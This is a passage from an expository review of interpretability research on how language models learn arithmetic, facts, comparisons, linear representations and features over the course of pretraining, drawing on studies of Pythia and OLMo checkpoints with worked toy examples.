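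For instance, one neuron responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. To respond to 226 − 68, it needs only a rough idea of the size of both numbers. Suppose that two other neurons, invented for this example, also respond:

- One responds when the first number is between 220 and 229 and the second between 65 and 74. The answer must then lie between 146 and 164, so it raises the scores of those numbers.
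- One responds when a number ending in 8 is subtracted from a number ending in 6, and raises the scores of numbers ending in 8.

If each neuron adds one point to every number it favours, the leading candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | 146 to 164 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

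Only 158, the right answer, gets a point from all three neurons, so it scores highest even though no single neuron calculates 226 − 68. Without the first neuron, 148 would tie with 158.

A real model has many more neurons with overlapping patterns, so it can often answer correctly without one kind. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one kind, accuracy on the sums that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Switching off neurons from several patterns that fitted a particular sum reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number whose patterns didn't fit. This is good evidence that the model uses these patterns, rather than just having neurons that respond to them.

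The patterns also help to explain the model's mistakes. On average, sums it got wrong had more matching neurons than sums it got right, but those neurons together raised the right answer's score slightly less. The model seems to fail because its patterns raise the right answer's score too little, not because it has too few of them.

Such patterns may also explain part of Pythia's performance gap. A neuron that responds when the first number is between 220 and 229 is useful only for those numbers, so a model may need to see them often to develop that neuron. Nikankin and colleagues did not test this.

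### Gradual change inside, steep curves outside

To see how these patterns develop, Nikankin and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The share of the final model's pattern neurons that already had their final role rose gradually. Other neurons were pattern neurons only temporarily, but the ones that lasted accounted for an average of 79% of the patterns' contribution at each checkpoint. At every checkpoint, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the model does not seem to have replaced an earlier method.

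Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the mechanism emerges steadily rather than abruptly. Their evidence covers only part of that claim, because the first checkpoint they analysed, at step 23,000, could already do arithmetic. The first useful patterns might have formed quickly before then. The measure also compares each checkpoint with the final one, so it has to reach 100% by the end.

Even if patterns accumulate steadily from the start, accuracy can rise steeply. A model answers correctly only when the right number has the highest score. Suppose that new patterns raise the right answer's score by 0.1 points every 1,000 steps, relative to its strongest rival. In a test of very similar sums, the right answer might start between 2.5 and 3.5 points behind. In a mixed test, it might start anywhere from 0 to 10 points behind. If the starting points are evenly spread, the results are:

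| Step | Points gained by the right answer | Accuracy on similar sums | Accuracy on mixed sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 | 0% | 20% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 50% | 30% |
| 40,000 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The same steady change inside the model produces a steep curve on one test and a straight line on the other. This may be one reason Mishra and colleagues, whose problems vary in wording and numbers, saw no jumps. A continuous score, such as the right answer's lead over the most likely wrong answer, would rise at a constant rate on both tests.

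### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow requests, a stage called instruction tuning. Mishra and colleagues compared three models before and after it. Most of Amber's skills improved, many of OLMo-2's stayed the same or got worse, and most of Llama 3.1 8B's got worse. None of the three improved at solving pairs of simultaneous equations, which were extremely hard for the original models. The skills that improved tended to need several steps, perhaps because the models had become better at understanding the question.

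Mishra and colleagues suggest that Amber gained more because it started out weaker. OLMo-2 had also finished pretraining on a mixture rich in mathematics. Such a mixture can itself produce a late jump on word problems, and instruction tuning may have undone some of that gain. The three developers used different instruction data, so the comparison can't separate these explanations from the effect of the data.

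*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines addition in three successive post-training versions of OLMo-3 7B. The sums have two, four or six digits, with a balanced number of carries. The three versions performed similarly when given the same written working, but all three did better with working written by the final version than with working from the earlier versions. The later stages therefore seem to have improved how the model sets out a sum more than its ability to reach the answer from given steps.

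## Are facts learned suddenly or one by one?

A model can work out 226 − 68 from patterns it has learned on other sums, but it has to store the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia separately, because it can't infer this from what it has learned about other countries. It also needs a general ability to find what it has stored about a name, which it can use for any country. In experiments with invented facts, this general ability appears after a long delay. The model's memory of each fact then strengthens over repeated exposures, but the model never learns some facts well enough to recall them.

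### A plateau before the first facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers only on invented biographies. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, an employer and a degree subject. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers used 20 in training and kept five for testing, so a model couldn't pass by repeating training sentences. The name always comes before the attribute, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics", so the loss on "Statistics" measures whether the model can recall the fact.

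The degree subjects come from a list of 100. A model that has learned only the list gives each subject a probability of 1/100, so its loss is ln 100, or about 4.6. The loss can fall below that only if the model learns something about particular people.

The loss fell quickly to this kind of baseline, stayed there for a long time, and then fell again as the models gradually learned which attributes belonged to whom. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. The same three phases appeared at several model sizes and learning rates, and even in a network that uses a running summary in place of attention.

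To predict "Statistics", a model has to draw information from the name. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that attention heads learn to do this during the plateau, and that until they do, errors on "Statistics" hardly affect how the model processes the name. They tested this by training a reference model and saving checkpoints. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights and on the same text, but with the attention weights of one reference checkpoint. The new model still had to learn everything else.

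The new model had no plateau when it used attention from after the plateau. Attention from earlier in the plateau helped less. Attention from steps 500 and 1,000 was worse than attention from an untrained model, probably because the heads were focused on words like "degree" and put little weight on the name. This is strong evidence that learning is delayed until attention develops, as it is when models learn to copy. But it doesn't explain why attention takes longer to develop when there are more people. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a model has to see the same person several times before it can learn from the text that attributes belong to individuals.

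If so, the plateau should be shorter when a few people appear very often. The researchers tested this by choosing the i-th person with a probability proportional to i^−α. At α = 0, everyone is equally common, while at α = 0.7, the most common of 64,000 people appears about 2,300 times as often as the rarest. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. After the plateau, however, an uneven distribution slows learning, because most people rarely appear. Recall was better when the model trained first on a small group and then on everyone equally than when the distribution stayed the same throughout.

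Zucchet and colleagues separated the recall mechanism from the stored facts more directly by switching a trained model to biographies of new people. Its recall of the old biographies collapsed within a few hundred steps, but its attention patterns barely changed, so the model had lost facts but kept the mechanism for looking them up. Earlier in training, it had begun to give confident wrong answers about unfamiliar people as soon as it could recall facts about familiar ones.

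Models trained on ordinary text may not show such a clear plateau, because some names appear extremely often in that text and the models can learn to look up facts about countries, companies and people at different times. Zucchet and colleagues expect similar plateaus for individual skills in ordinary training, but this is speculation.

### Gains and losses for a single fact

Hoyeon Chang and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts in much larger models in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the training of OLMo 1B and 7B from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. The models saw a third of the passages once, a third ten times in the same words, and a third in ten different wordings, with 100 steps between exposures. After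 each step, they measured the log-probability the model assigned to phrases that it could predict only if it had learned the passage.

The log-probability rose within a few steps of each exposure to the passage, then fell until the next one. It rose most for sentences copied from the passage, less for paraphrases, and least for sentences that combined several of its statements. The 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model, but later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones. Longer training therefore seems to help mainly by giving a model more exposures, not by making it better at learning from each one.

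Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues found that the share of the gain that remained fell by a roughly constant amount each time the training since the last exposure grew tenfold:

share remaining = a × log₁₀(T / t),

where t is the number of tokens since the last exposure and T is the number after which nothing remains. For passages repeated word for word in the 7B model, starting from the 500-billion-token checkpoint, a was about 0.25 and T about 100 billion tokens.

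These values show how a fact can appear in the training text again and again without the model ever retaining it. Suppose that each exposure adds one unit of log-probability, and that a share r of the total remains when the next exposure comes. Just after the n-th exposure, the total is

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − r):

| Tokens between exposures | Share remaining (r) | After 1st exposure | After 2nd | After 3rd | After 4th | Upper limit |
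|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 75% | 1 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 2.73 | 4 |
| 1 billion | 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 10 billion | 25% | 1 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 100 billion | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose also that the right answer becomes the model's most probable one when the total exceeds 2. A fact that comes up every 100 million tokens passes this threshold at the third exposure, with a total of 2.31. Just before the fourth, the total has dropped to 1.73 and the model gets the question wrong again. After the fourth exposure, the total stays above 2. On a test that counts only right answers, this fact would appear suddenly, vanish and return, although every exposure added the same amount. The facts in the other three rows never pass the threshold, however long training lasts.

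The series simplifies forgetting by removing the same share in every gap. Older gains may fade more slowly than recent ones, and related text gives real facts some support. The figure of 100 billion tokens is an extrapolation, because Hoyeon Chang and colleagues followed forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, or six billion tokens, after the last exposure. They did not check which answers the models would have given.

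The limit also depends on the training setup. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the estimate of T for exact wording fell from about 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Much of that difference comes from measuring in tokens, because smaller batches mean many more updates for the same amount of text. Measured in training steps, the estimate fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000.

Models learn different facts at different times, so the average score on a test of many facts should rise gradually. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found a gradual rise in 360M models whose pretraining text included invented facts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling added about the same amount.

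### When repetition doesn't help

Forgetting between exposures can't explain every failure to learn a fact. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with Pythia's design on web text mixed with invented biographies. When 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70M model could recall almost nothing from them, even after 512 billion tokens and about 3,000 exposures to each person. The model saw each person about once every 170 million tokens, far more often than the estimated limit for OLMo-7B.

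A small change in the training mixture could greatly change how many facts a model learned. A 410M model trained on 1.28 million biographies recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the text, but 80% of them when biographies made up 40%. With the mixture held constant, recall was also near zero below a certain model size and rose steeply above it. The jumps remained when Gu and colleagues measured loss, so the all-or-nothing scoring of answers can't account for them.

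Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses it where it lowers the loss most. Using a unit of capacity to store a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to f, the fact's frequency in the text. Using it on general web text brings a benefit that shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as M^−α, this benefit is proportional to M^−(α+1). A fact is therefore worth storing only if its frequency exceeds a threshold,

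f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15 in a test with biographies of varying frequency. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

The theory also correctly predicts that removing biographies can raise accuracy, since each remaining one then appears more often. In one test with a 410M model, keeping 56% of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 40%, while keeping 62.5% left it near zero.

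All these jumps are differences between separate training runs, so they don't show that facts appear suddenly within one run. The jumps are sharp partly because the biographies in most of the experiments were equally common and equally hard to learn, so they all became worth storing at the same point. Gu and colleagues expect a less visible transition for a varied source like Wikipedia, where each fact has its own threshold.

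### Recall inside OLMo-7B

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) tested OLMo-7B on real facts at 40 checkpoints, from 20 billion to 838 billion training tokens, and again when training was finished. By about 105 billion tokens, the model correctly predicted the first token of the answer for 80% of facts about locations. It reached 80% on facts about people's names, such as the author of a book, by about 294 billion.

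Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names take longer to learn because there are more possible names. Their "location" group supports this, since it also includes official languages and the sports that athletes play, which have few possible answers even though they aren't places.

The researchers also traced which attention heads contributed to each prediction. They called a head general if it contributed throughout the sentences, and specialized if it contributed mainly to the answers for one relation, such as capital cities, or for one fact. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233, and heads specialized in single facts increased from 11 to 99.

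The group of fact-specific heads changed the most. Of the heads that were fact-specific in either the last of the 40 checkpoints or the finished model, only 20% were fact-specific in both. But more than two-thirds of the training run took place between those two points, so the group may have changed gradually.

Hakimi and colleagues found that the feed-forward networks, where Zucchet and colleagues think models store facts, mostly kept general roles. This is weak evidence that storage is stable, because the analysis treated each layer's feed-forward network as one unit. Individual neurons could have changed roles without affecting the result.

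### One fact, several dates

The point in training at which a model learns a fact also depends on how the researcher asks for it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, using six formats that included sentence completion, multiple-choice questions and true-or-false judgments.

Suppose a model can complete "The capital of France is" and can already answer multiple-choice questions about many other countries. If both formats drew on one stored fact, the model should also answer the multiple-choice question about France. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that tested this, the model could not give the fact in the second format by the expected checkpoint.

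Facts that the model could produce usually carried over to the other formats, while facts that it could only recognize often did not. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight finished models further on invented facts and found that the models likewise learned to judge whether an answer was right before they could supply it. This gap was not visible in the training loss. A checkpoint study that uses true-or-false questions will therefore tend to give earlier dates for when facts were learned than a study that asks for the answer.

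### Which country is larger?

To say whether France or Brazil is larger, a model needs two stored facts and a way to compare them, but it can also guess from the names or their order. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied how these strategies change during training. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in OLMo-2's training text, though Brazil is 15 times as large. Asking the question in both orders separates three possible rules:

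| Rule | Answer to "France and Brazil" | Answer to "Brazil and France" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more frequent name | France | France |
| Choose the first name | France | Brazil |
| Choose the larger country | Brazil | Brazil |

At each checkpoint, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices over many pairs:

P(first name) = σ(b₀ + b₁ log(n₁/n₂) + b₂ log(v₁/v₂)).

Here n₁ and n₂ are how many times each country's name has appeared in training so far, v₁ and v₂ are the true values, such as areas, and σ converts any number into a probability. Since every pair appears in both orders, b₀ measures a preference for the name listed first or second, whatever the countries are.

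The researchers measured each term's importance by removing it and recording how much less accurately the regression predicted the model's choices. If the regression predicted 85% of choices with all three terms and 70% without frequency, frequency would score 15 points. The term with the highest score marks the model's current phase. A high score for true values shows that the model's choices follow the real areas, but not how the model arrives at those choices.

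### Changing the text

Chan and colleagues first trained 163M models on text from OLMo-2's collection. Models this small don't learn the comparison from ordinary text, so the researchers added generated sentences that compared two countries correctly. They trained three seeds with each amount:

| Share of comparison sentences | Order of phases |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | Frequency, then position until the end |
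| 0.1% | Frequency, then a short position phase, then true values from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then true values within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase was almost the same in every case. It was strongest at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. The researchers saved checkpoints only every 200 steps, so the phase may have peaked earlier.

A model trained on text with 1% comparison sentences might have memorized the answer for each pair. Chan and colleagues therefore left a fifth of the pairs out of the training text. Late in training, the model's choices followed the true values about as closely on the omitted pairs as on the others.

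The researchers then changed how often each country appeared, keeping the share of comparison sentences at 0.1%. In ordinary text, a few countries are very common and most are rare. When they selected text in which all countries were about equally common, the frequency phase became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when the comparison sentences were balanced too, and the models then began to use true values earliest. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the first phase, although selecting different passages also changes the topics covered.

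The result seems to conflict with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that uneven frequencies shorten the plateau. But a model can develop a recall mechanism from a few people who appear very often, while comparing countries in general also requires knowing the areas of rare ones. Uneven text also makes the frequency shortcut available, which often works here because countries that appear more often tend to be larger (a correlation of 0.62).

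### The same phases in OLMo-2

Chan and colleagues next analysed 26 checkpoints from each of four OLMo-2 models, which had trained without the added sentences. On country area, all four started with frequency and moved on to position. The 32B model began to use true values at about 400 billion tokens and the 13B model at about 1 trillion. The 1B and 7B models never did. These are their accuracies on the comparison test during the main pretraining stage:

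| Tokens | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 62.3% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 56.4% |
| About 50 billion | 56.6% | 50.8% | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| About 200 billion | 50.3% | 55.8% | 59.3% | 60.1% |
| About 400 billion | 50.5% | 64.2% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| About 1 trillion | 45.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| End of the stage | 60.9% | 64.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here. The 7B model was more accurate at 9 billion tokens than at the end of training, but its choices didn't follow the true values at either point. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more, so a model can get a score like this by choosing the name that appears more often.

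The 32B model's accuracy rose from 60% to 82% between about 200 billion and 700 billion tokens, gaining four to nine points in each of four intervals rather than improving in a single jump.

The researchers also tested the 32B model on nine comparisons, including people's birth years and universities' endowments. Each had two versions, one asking for the larger value and one for the smaller. At the first checkpoint, frequency was the most important term in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value. The more frequent name is usually the wrong answer in those, so the model wasn't just showing early knowledge of the answers. Some comparisons skipped a phase, but the phases that did appear mostly came in the same order.

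In the position phase, the order of the options could determine most of a model's answers. At 84 billion tokens, when asked which of two people was born more recently, the 32B model chose the second name in both orders for 72.5% of pairs. At the end of the stage, when asked to compare the areas of two countries, it chose the right country in both orders for 78.1% of pairs.

OLMo-2 1B has no public checkpoint before step 1,000, when the frequency phase is already fading. Chan and colleagues therefore retrained the model from random weights for 1,000 steps and tested it every 200 steps. In seven of the nine comparisons, frequency was the most important term at all five tests. For the area of US states, its score fell from 21.3 points at step 200 to 8.3 at step 1,000.

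The evidence is stronger for some of the seven comparisons than for others. On the release years of films, frequency never scored more than 2 points. In the other two comparisons, films' box-office takings and states' populations, true values scored highest throughout. Chan and colleagues attribute these two results to noise, because the 1B model is still poor at both at the end of training.

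## When do linear representations of the world form?

By about 400 billion training tokens, OLMo-2 32B's choices between two countries follow the countries' real areas. Researchers can't tell from these choices how the model stores the areas, so they examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. The model has a linear representation of some information if a linear function can recover that information from the activations.

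Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. These activations for four cities are invented:

| City | First number | Second number | 20 × first + 10 × second | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 2.0 | 2.0 | 60 | 60° N |
| Rome | 2.0 | 0.2 | 42 | 42° N |
| Cairo | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30 | 30° N |
| Nairobi | 0.5 | −1.1 | −1 | 1° S |

A weighted sum of the two numbers gives the latitude, though neither number does by itself. If you plotted the cities by these two numbers, latitude would rise fastest in one direction (two units across for every one up) and stay the same at right angles to it. A researcher finds the weights by fitting a probe to cities whose latitudes are known, then tests the probe on other cities.

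### Maps in finished models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted probes like this to the names of places, historical figures, works of art and news headlines. In Llama-2 70B, a linear probe explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world and a nonlinear probe explained 93%, so the linear probe recovered nearly all of the information that either could find. The Pythia models did much worse. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

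A probe can also learn geography that the model doesn't represent. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could still learn to put each place at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore fitted probes with one whole country left out of the training data. The average error for places in the missing country rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The probes tended to put these places in the right position relative to others, but not at the right coordinates. The model therefore seems to encode more than which country each place is in, although the probe learned some of the geography from its own training examples.

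A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe recovers, as *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with a neuron in Llama-2 7B that tracks release dates. When they fixed its activation at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, a film and a book appeared.

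Gurnee and Tegmark suggested using checkpoints to test whether a model's map of the world forms at one point in training or gradually. No published study appears to have done this for representations of place or time, but researchers have tracked other linear representations through training.

### How often a pair must occur

A relation between two things can be linear too. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", let s be its vector for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and o the final vector from which it predicts "trumpet". The relation is linear if

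o ≈ Ws + b,

where the same matrix W and vector b also work for other musicians. For example, W might double the first number and halve the second, and b might add 1 and 3. A subject at (2, 2) would then give an object at (5, 4).

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied when 24 factual relations take this form. For each relation, they estimated W and b from eight examples by calculating how small changes in s affect o. They then used the formula in reverse, for example changing the vector for "Miles Davis" so that the model would predict "guitar". A relation's causality is the share of such edits that work. Unlike a probe's accuracy, causality measures an effect on the model's output.

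They also counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs had co-occurred, on average, at least this often:

- about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B
- about 2,000 times in GPT-J, a 6B model trained on the Pile
- about 4,000 times in OLMo-1B

The larger models needed fewer examples, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

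In OLMo, the threshold held at all eight checkpoints tested, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Frequency is therefore a better guide than the training step to when a linear representation forms, because at any one step some relations have appeared in the training data far more often than others. A relation whose pairs co-occur 25 times per billion tokens reaches 1,000 co-occurrences after 40 billion tokens, while one whose pairs co-occur 0.5 times per billion needs 2 trillion. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's whole training run, and at that rate would need about 95 trillion tokens to reach 1,000. That relation's causality was still 44% at the end of training.

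Causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the pairs co-occurred, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the object's. But Merullo and colleagues did not change the frequencies and retrain the models, so some other property of common relations could be responsible. The thresholds are also averages over whole relations, so they can't be used to tell when the linear representation of a single fact forms. The researchers tried to use how linear a relation was to estimate how often a particular pair in it had co-occurred, but they did little better than guessing the average.

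### A direction for truth

Probes can also separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues built a small model to show how a direction for truth could arise. Each training example has two subjects, each followed by an attribute. Both attributes are right in true examples, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo", and random in false ones, such as "France Lima Japan Oslo".

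A model that notices that "Lima" is wrong can avoid betting heavily on "Tokyo". If the share of true examples is ρ and there are very many possible attributes, this knowledge lowers the loss on the last word by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits.

The benefit is one whole bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are, as in the main experiment.

The one-layer transformer learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches it had memorized the facts, and it predicted "Tokyo" with near certainty even after the false statement "France Lima". A probe could distinguish true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and this change was abrupt. At about the same time, the model became less confident in its predictions after a false statement. Raising the share of true examples delayed the second phase, as expected if the model learns the distinction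 more slowly when it is less useful.

The direction for truth depends on normalization, a standard operation that rescales each activation vector to a fixed length. In a simplified version, the first number is the difference between the attribute the model expected and the one it read, and the second is a constant:

| Statement | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| True | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
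| False | (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| False, with the opposite difference | (−1, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

Before normalization, the true statement lies between the two false ones, so no straight line can separate them. After normalization, the second number alone separates them. Normalization also makes the model's prediction sharper after a true statement, because the vector is shorter than after a false one, so rescaling enlarges the parts that favour the right answer more.

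This explanation depends on false statements tending to occur together in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on news articles with labelled events, and found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" twice as often as expected by chance. But this doesn't show that false claims cluster, because the label marks events that didn't happen according to the article, and an article can truthfully report that a deal fell through.

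Their experiment on Llama 3 8B is more convincing. The right answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. When the researchers shifted the activations in the direction from false to true, the right answer generally became more probable, so this direction affects the model's predictions.

They also tested 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They gave the model a series of factual statements, either all true or all false before the last one. They recorded how often it completed the last statement correctly and how well a probe could tell which kind of context came before. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true context above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing:

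| Step | Correct completions | Share of final level | Probe score | Share of final gain over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 1% | 0.467 | None |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 28% | 0.587 | 26% |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 50% | 0.648 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 63% | 0.667 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 75% | 0.754 | 77% |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 88% | 0.802 | 91% |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 100% | 0.831 | 100% |

Ravfogel and colleagues think these results resemble the two phases, with a more gradual second phase. But the two measures rise almost together, and the probe's small lag disappears by step 20,000. If the model memorizes each fact some time before it can use that fact to detect falsehood, averaging over many facts could hide the delay. The researchers also found no sign that normalization creates the truth direction in Pythia, where the direction becomes clearer gradually over many layers.

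### When features begin to form

A probe can detect only what the researcher already has labels for. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) instead used crosscoders, which Bayazit and colleagues used to study grammar, to extract tens of thousands of features from Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They measured how strongly each feature contributed to the model's activations at each of 32 checkpoints.

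Some features exist in the random initial weights. They weaken suddenly around step 128, recover and then slowly fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000. At about this point, features also turn almost at right angles to their earlier directions. Pythia's checkpoints are far apart at this stage, so features may start forming at more varied times than it appears. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) similarly found that features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M appeared, disappeared and reorganized about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than later.

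Features that start forming at about the same time can develop at different speeds. Ge and colleagues found that some reached full strength abruptly and others gradually. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that respond to a repeated token and help predict the token that followed it earlier appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads form in Pythia by about step 1,000, so the model can evidently copy long before most of these features develop.

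The evidence that complex features come later is weaker. Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the training step at which each feature was strongest, so timing and complexity share only about a tenth of their variance. A feature may also have first appeared long before that step.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

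Researchers can also measure how many directions a model's activations occupy, without identifying what any of them represent. If pᵢ is the share of the activations' variance along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions, the effective dimension is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If two directions each have half of the variance, the result is 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, the result is 1.4, and if one has all of it, the result is 1.

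Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found three phases in the training of Pythia and OLMo-2. The effective dimension of the representations collapsed during the learning-rate warm-up, then grew to two or three times its size, and later shrank again as variance concentrated in the strongest directions. The loss fell almost steadily throughout.

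*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) dated the first of these changes more precisely in three Pythia models. On prompts for seven tasks, the effective dimension fell by 50% to 90%, reached its lowest point between steps 32 and 256, and then partly recovered. Pythia's predictions depend mostly on word frequency during this period. Predicting much the same common words everywhere requires little variation in activations, which may explain the drop.

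Li and colleagues link the later phases to particular abilities. Pythia's predictions matched n-gram statistics most closely near the end of the expansion phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, then rose steeply, mostly during the compression phase, while accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose through both phases. As with other tests of facts, the question format could explain part of this difference.

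Li and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational, and one of their tests weakens the case for a simple causal explanation. Removing the ten strongest directions from Pythia-1B's activations barely changed its SciQ accuracy, from 83.8% to 84.9%, while keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5%, about the level of guessing. The model's answers therefore depend on information outside the directions that dominate during compression.

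The three phases also appeared in a simple linear model trained to sort examples into classes. The model separated the common classes first. It separated the rare ones later and reused the strongest directions for them, because it had fewer dimensions than classes. The compression disappeared when all classes were equally common or the model had enough dimensions. Language models meet both conditions for compression, since word frequencies are very uneven and vocabularies have many more entries than activation vectors have dimensions.

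Billa suggests that the early collapse and recovery could be a sign that a skill will appear later. In Pythia-2.8B, both were over by step 1,000, and the model's score on a logical deduction task stayed at 0% up to step 10,000, then rose to 24% at step 50,000 and 50% by the end of training. But the same collapse happened in Pythia-410M, which peaked at 28% on this task and then fell to 4%. A change that affects every task early in training will precede any skill that appears late, so it can't be used to predict which skills will appear.

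### Can a probe find an answer before the model gives it?

Billa also trained small transformers on tasks such as addition, sorting and parity, and fitted probes to their activations. At the last checkpoint before a model reached 50% accuracy, the probes nearly always scored much higher than the model. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the probes were scored on individual characters and the models on whole answers.

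In the parity task, the model has to write "ODD" or "EVEN" one letter at a time. A probe that guesses the first letter but can predict the rest once that letter is written gets six letters out of seven right on average, or 86%. For the smallest model, the probe scored 87% and the model itself 49%, so both scores could have been reached without any information about parity.

The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's is larger for sorting. For the smallest model, the probe got 98% of characters right. If errors were independent, that would make over 80% of whole answers correct, but the model sorted only 34% of lists correctly. Even here, the probe may have computed part of the answer itself, because it was trained on the right answers.

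In other cases, the model's behaviour changes at least as early as the probe's score. Ravfogel and colleagues measured how much less certain Pythia-6.9B's predictions were after false statements than after true ones. By step 3,000, this difference had reached 42% of its final size, while the probe's score had made 26% of its final gain. Liu and colleagues compared groups of skills in RoBERTa and found that longer training improved scores on benchmarks that require more complex knowledge, and on probes for that kind of knowledge.

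Merullo and colleagues found that edits sometimes work more often than the model answers correctly, and sometimes less often. At one point in training, edits to the relation between countries and their foods worked 65% of the time, while the model answered only 42% of questions about it correctly, even with solved examples in the prompt. For stars and constellations, the finished OLMo-7B answered 84% of questions correctly, but only 44% of edits worked. The model must recall many constellations by some method that the linear formula doesn't capture, which Merullo and colleagues don't identify.

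## How consistent are order and timing across model sizes?

The four OLMo-2 models that Chan and colleagues tested on comparing countries went through the same early phases, but the 32B model began to use the countries' true areas well before the 13B model, and the two smaller models never did. The models shared an order but not a timetable. A claim that models learn consistently could mean any of these:

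- Models learn skills in the same order, such as copying before arithmetic.
- They learn each skill after the same number of tokens.
- They learn each skill when their loss reaches the same level.
- Every seed ends up with the same skills.

If each skill appeared at a fixed loss, all models would learn the skills in the same order, because loss passes through higher values before lower ones. Larger models would learn each skill after fewer tokens, since their loss falls faster, and small models whose loss never fell far enough would never learn the hardest skills. But models could also share an order while learning the same skill at different losses or token counts, and with outcomes that vary between seeds.

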